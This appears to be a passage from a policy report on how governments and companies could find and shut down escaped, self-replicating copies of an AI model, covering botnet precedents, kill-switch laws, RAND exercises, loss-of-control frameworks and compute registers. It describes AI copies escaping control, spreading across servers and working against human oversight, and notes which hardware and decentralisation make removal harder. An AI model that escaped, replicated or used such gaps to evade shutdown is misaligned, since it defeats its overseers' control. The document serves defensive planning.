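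Borders slow removal mainly when the computers' owner is foreign. An American cloud company can close an account in its Irish data center about as easily as one in Virginia. If a foreign owner refuses, American authorities need another government's help, and the formal channels are slow. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that foreign governments' requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. A copy that made a new one every 30 days would make about ten in that time, though governments would surely treat a spreading AI more urgently than an ordinary evidence request.

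### What botnet takedowns suggest

The closest precedent is the removal of botnets, networks of hacked computers that criminals control remotely. Three well-documented cases had quite different results.

The Emotet malware appeared in 2014 and became one of the main ways for criminals to get into companies' networks. German investigators began working on it in August 2018. In January 2021, police in eight countries seized its control servers, and that April they used its own update system to remove it from infected computers. Emotet was back by November of that year.

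In August 2023, an operation led by the FBI took over Qakbot, malware that had been running since 2008, and uninstalled it from infected computers. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 of them. Microsoft saw criminals distributing a new version that December, less than four months later.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, infected millions of computers. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers largely stopped its makers from controlling it, but they couldn't remove it from the infected machines. About 400,000 still carried it in 2015.

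In the first two cases, authorities removed hundreds of thousands of infections almost at once because the infected computers took instructions from a small number of servers. The botnets came back because people rebuilt them, and Conficker was mostly harmless without its makers. Copies of an AI model might not have a central weak point, since each contains the whole model and could still act and replicate after losing contact with the others.

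Hardware makes the comparison with botnets more favourable to defenders. Botnet software is small and runs on ordinary computers, whose owners may never notice it. A large model needs scarce chips that use a lot of power. One copy of Kimi K3 takes 20 to 35 H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, or 14 to 25 kilowatts in total before cooling. At $2 an hour per chip, they would rent for at least $350,000 a year. Whoever pays for the chips, or loses the rental income from them, has a strong reason to check what they are doing. Defenders lose this advantage when a model is small enough to run on gaming cards or household devices, because its copies would be much more like a botnet.

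### Who can order a shutdown

If an owner refuses to act, someone needs the legal power to force the owner to do so. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough. They think the realistic route is a court order to the company running the site. Cutting grid power is a weak backstop, partly because on-site generators and batteries kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

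Some existing laws might help. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) listed the Defense Production Act, the export regulations and the president's emergency economic powers among the most promising. But they were considering how the government could track and license models, and they thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

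*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the Commerce Department's attempt to use the export regulations against two AI models. A letter that reached Anthropic on June 12, 2026 ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The department didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it probably relied on a type of letter that can impose a licence requirement immediately, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

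The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a model when one identifiable company can withdraw it and is willing to comply. It is a poor guide to removing escaped copies, because the order required a developer to cut off its users, whereas stopping an escaped copy would require the owner of the hardware to cut off a customer or an intruder.

A bill in Congress would give the government a more direct power. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its developer to take one of these steps after consulting two other officials.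 *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost at least $100 million to train and sets fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

The bill is poorly suited to escaped copies because it places the duty on developers, who no longer control the hardware once a copy has escaped. It also exempts incidents during red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave). Depending on how regulators read that exemption, it might have covered the July incident, which began in a hacking test.

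California is considering a similar power. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). The recommendations he released in November would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of systems they consider dangerous (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026).

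Critics object both to the vagueness of such powers and to the switches themselves. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that lawmakers haven't made clear who would decide, what they would shut off or when it would be justified. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that a mandatory switch would cause disaster. That seems overstated, but a switch that can stop a widely used model everywhere would be an attractive target for hackers, and a false alarm would harm hospitals or utilities that relied on the model. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out that decision.

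The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the provider if it refuses. These powers were due to begin in August 2026. Like the American bill, they apply to the company that supplies the model. National police and courts would probably have to handle shutting down a third party's server that hosts a copy, so copies in ten member states might need ten separate orders.

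The United Kingdom seems to have no law written for shutting down an AI. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage, and these could presumably cover data centers. But the government did not use that power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a few quiet copies might not meet the threshold. A cybersecurity bill introduced in November 2025 would let ministers direct regulated companies, including large data centers, to act against threats to national security. Parliament was still considering it in early 2026.

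### Plans and rehearsals

Even officials with the right powers would need to decide when to use them. In the 2025 RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and governments had no common way to analyse the risk. The report recommends that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. It also warns that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

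Another RAND team tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In all, 50 current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, investigators attributed it to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

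The players' main difficulty was not knowing who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for war if China had attacked, but to get China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. The July incident suggests this problem is realistic, since Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. Isolating data centers that might be compromised was one of the few steps the players would have taken in either case.

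Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. That is weak evidence about a real outbreak, because the scenario began with agents already all over the world and didn't test whether anyone could have stopped them earlier. The players also complained that the government had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. This complaint is more useful because it doesn't depend on how the fictional AI behaved.

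Gruetzemacher's framework is an attempt at such a plan. It separates accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, from incidents in which an AI works against human control. For accidents, it proposes automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If an AI were working against human control, officials would escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

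The framework sorts measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 measures affect at most one data center. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or parts of a network, and Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, with catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to call for Class 1 measures, because an AI that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread to many. Concentration might keep more incidents in Class 0, where the response causes little enough disruption for officials to use it on suspicion alone.

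After stopping an AI from operating, responders would still have to remove it, or it would run again once the machines were reconnected. This is a serious problem for any short shutdown, since pressure to restore service would build within hours while a thorough search might take weeks. The framework deliberately leaves out detection and verification, so it begins only after the stage that took OpenAI the longest.

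Officials also need a way to judge how serious an incident is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed 12 published scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). From these they derived three degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
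- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

A copy on one cooperative company's server would count as a deviation, but a hundred quiet copies on servers with unrelated owners are harder to classify, because they would be very persistent while having done little damage. A government that waited for the damage would miss the period when the copies were easiest to remove. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing emergency response plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect.

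### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three options the United States might use quickly and alone if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread worldwide, but none looked reliable.

One option for shutting down copies that have spread is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, especially in large data centers, and damage to power grids would hurt the people fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

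A global internet shutdown would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But no single organisation can shut down the internet, and many of those that would have to cooperate are outside the United States. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the copies. People would then have to find and remove them without the internet, while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled to operate.

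Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools, either to compete with the rogue AI for computing power or to hunt it down. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work, though highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence to beat the rogue AI that people couldn't control it either. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since it could use whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. Concentrated chip ownership strengthens that advantage as long as the owners side with the defenders.

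Vermeer concludes that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is especially important because the available responses are so poor. These conclusions apply to the worst case. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, but thinks they would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. That is much more likely with a frontier model that needs racks of specialized chips than with a small one that runs on household devices.

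### Proposals for finding the hardware faster

Several proposals would help authorities find hardware, though most were designed for other purposes. In a chip location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That is usually enough to tell whether it is in roughly the right part of the world.

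The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring such checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would require them on exported advanced chips, but it had not become law by the start of 2026. Nvidia has argued that building tracking or kill switches into chips would give hackers weaknesses to exploit and damage trust in American technology. In December 2025, however, the company said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install.

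Location checks would help most with smuggled chips. They would help much less with an escaped model on a legally owned chip, because the chip would be where it should be and the check wouldn't show what is running on it.

With a register of large computing clusters, authorities would know whom to contact. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. That threshold suited the training of frontier models but was far too high for finding copies, since a cluster just below it could hold about 1,400 copies of K3.

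The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) contains a draft treaty that would put clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. One copy of K3 needs at least 20 H100s, so the treaty would cover nearly every site that could run one at a useful speed. But it depends on the United States and China agreeing to halt dangerous advances in AI, a far bigger step than sharing a list of data centers.

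A low threshold would also bring in thousands of universities and ordinary companies, many of which would object to the paperwork and to revealing how much computing power they own. The register would need constant updating as chips changed hands. It would also have to be very secure, because a list of every site able to host a frontier model would be just as useful to an AI looking for somewhere to run.
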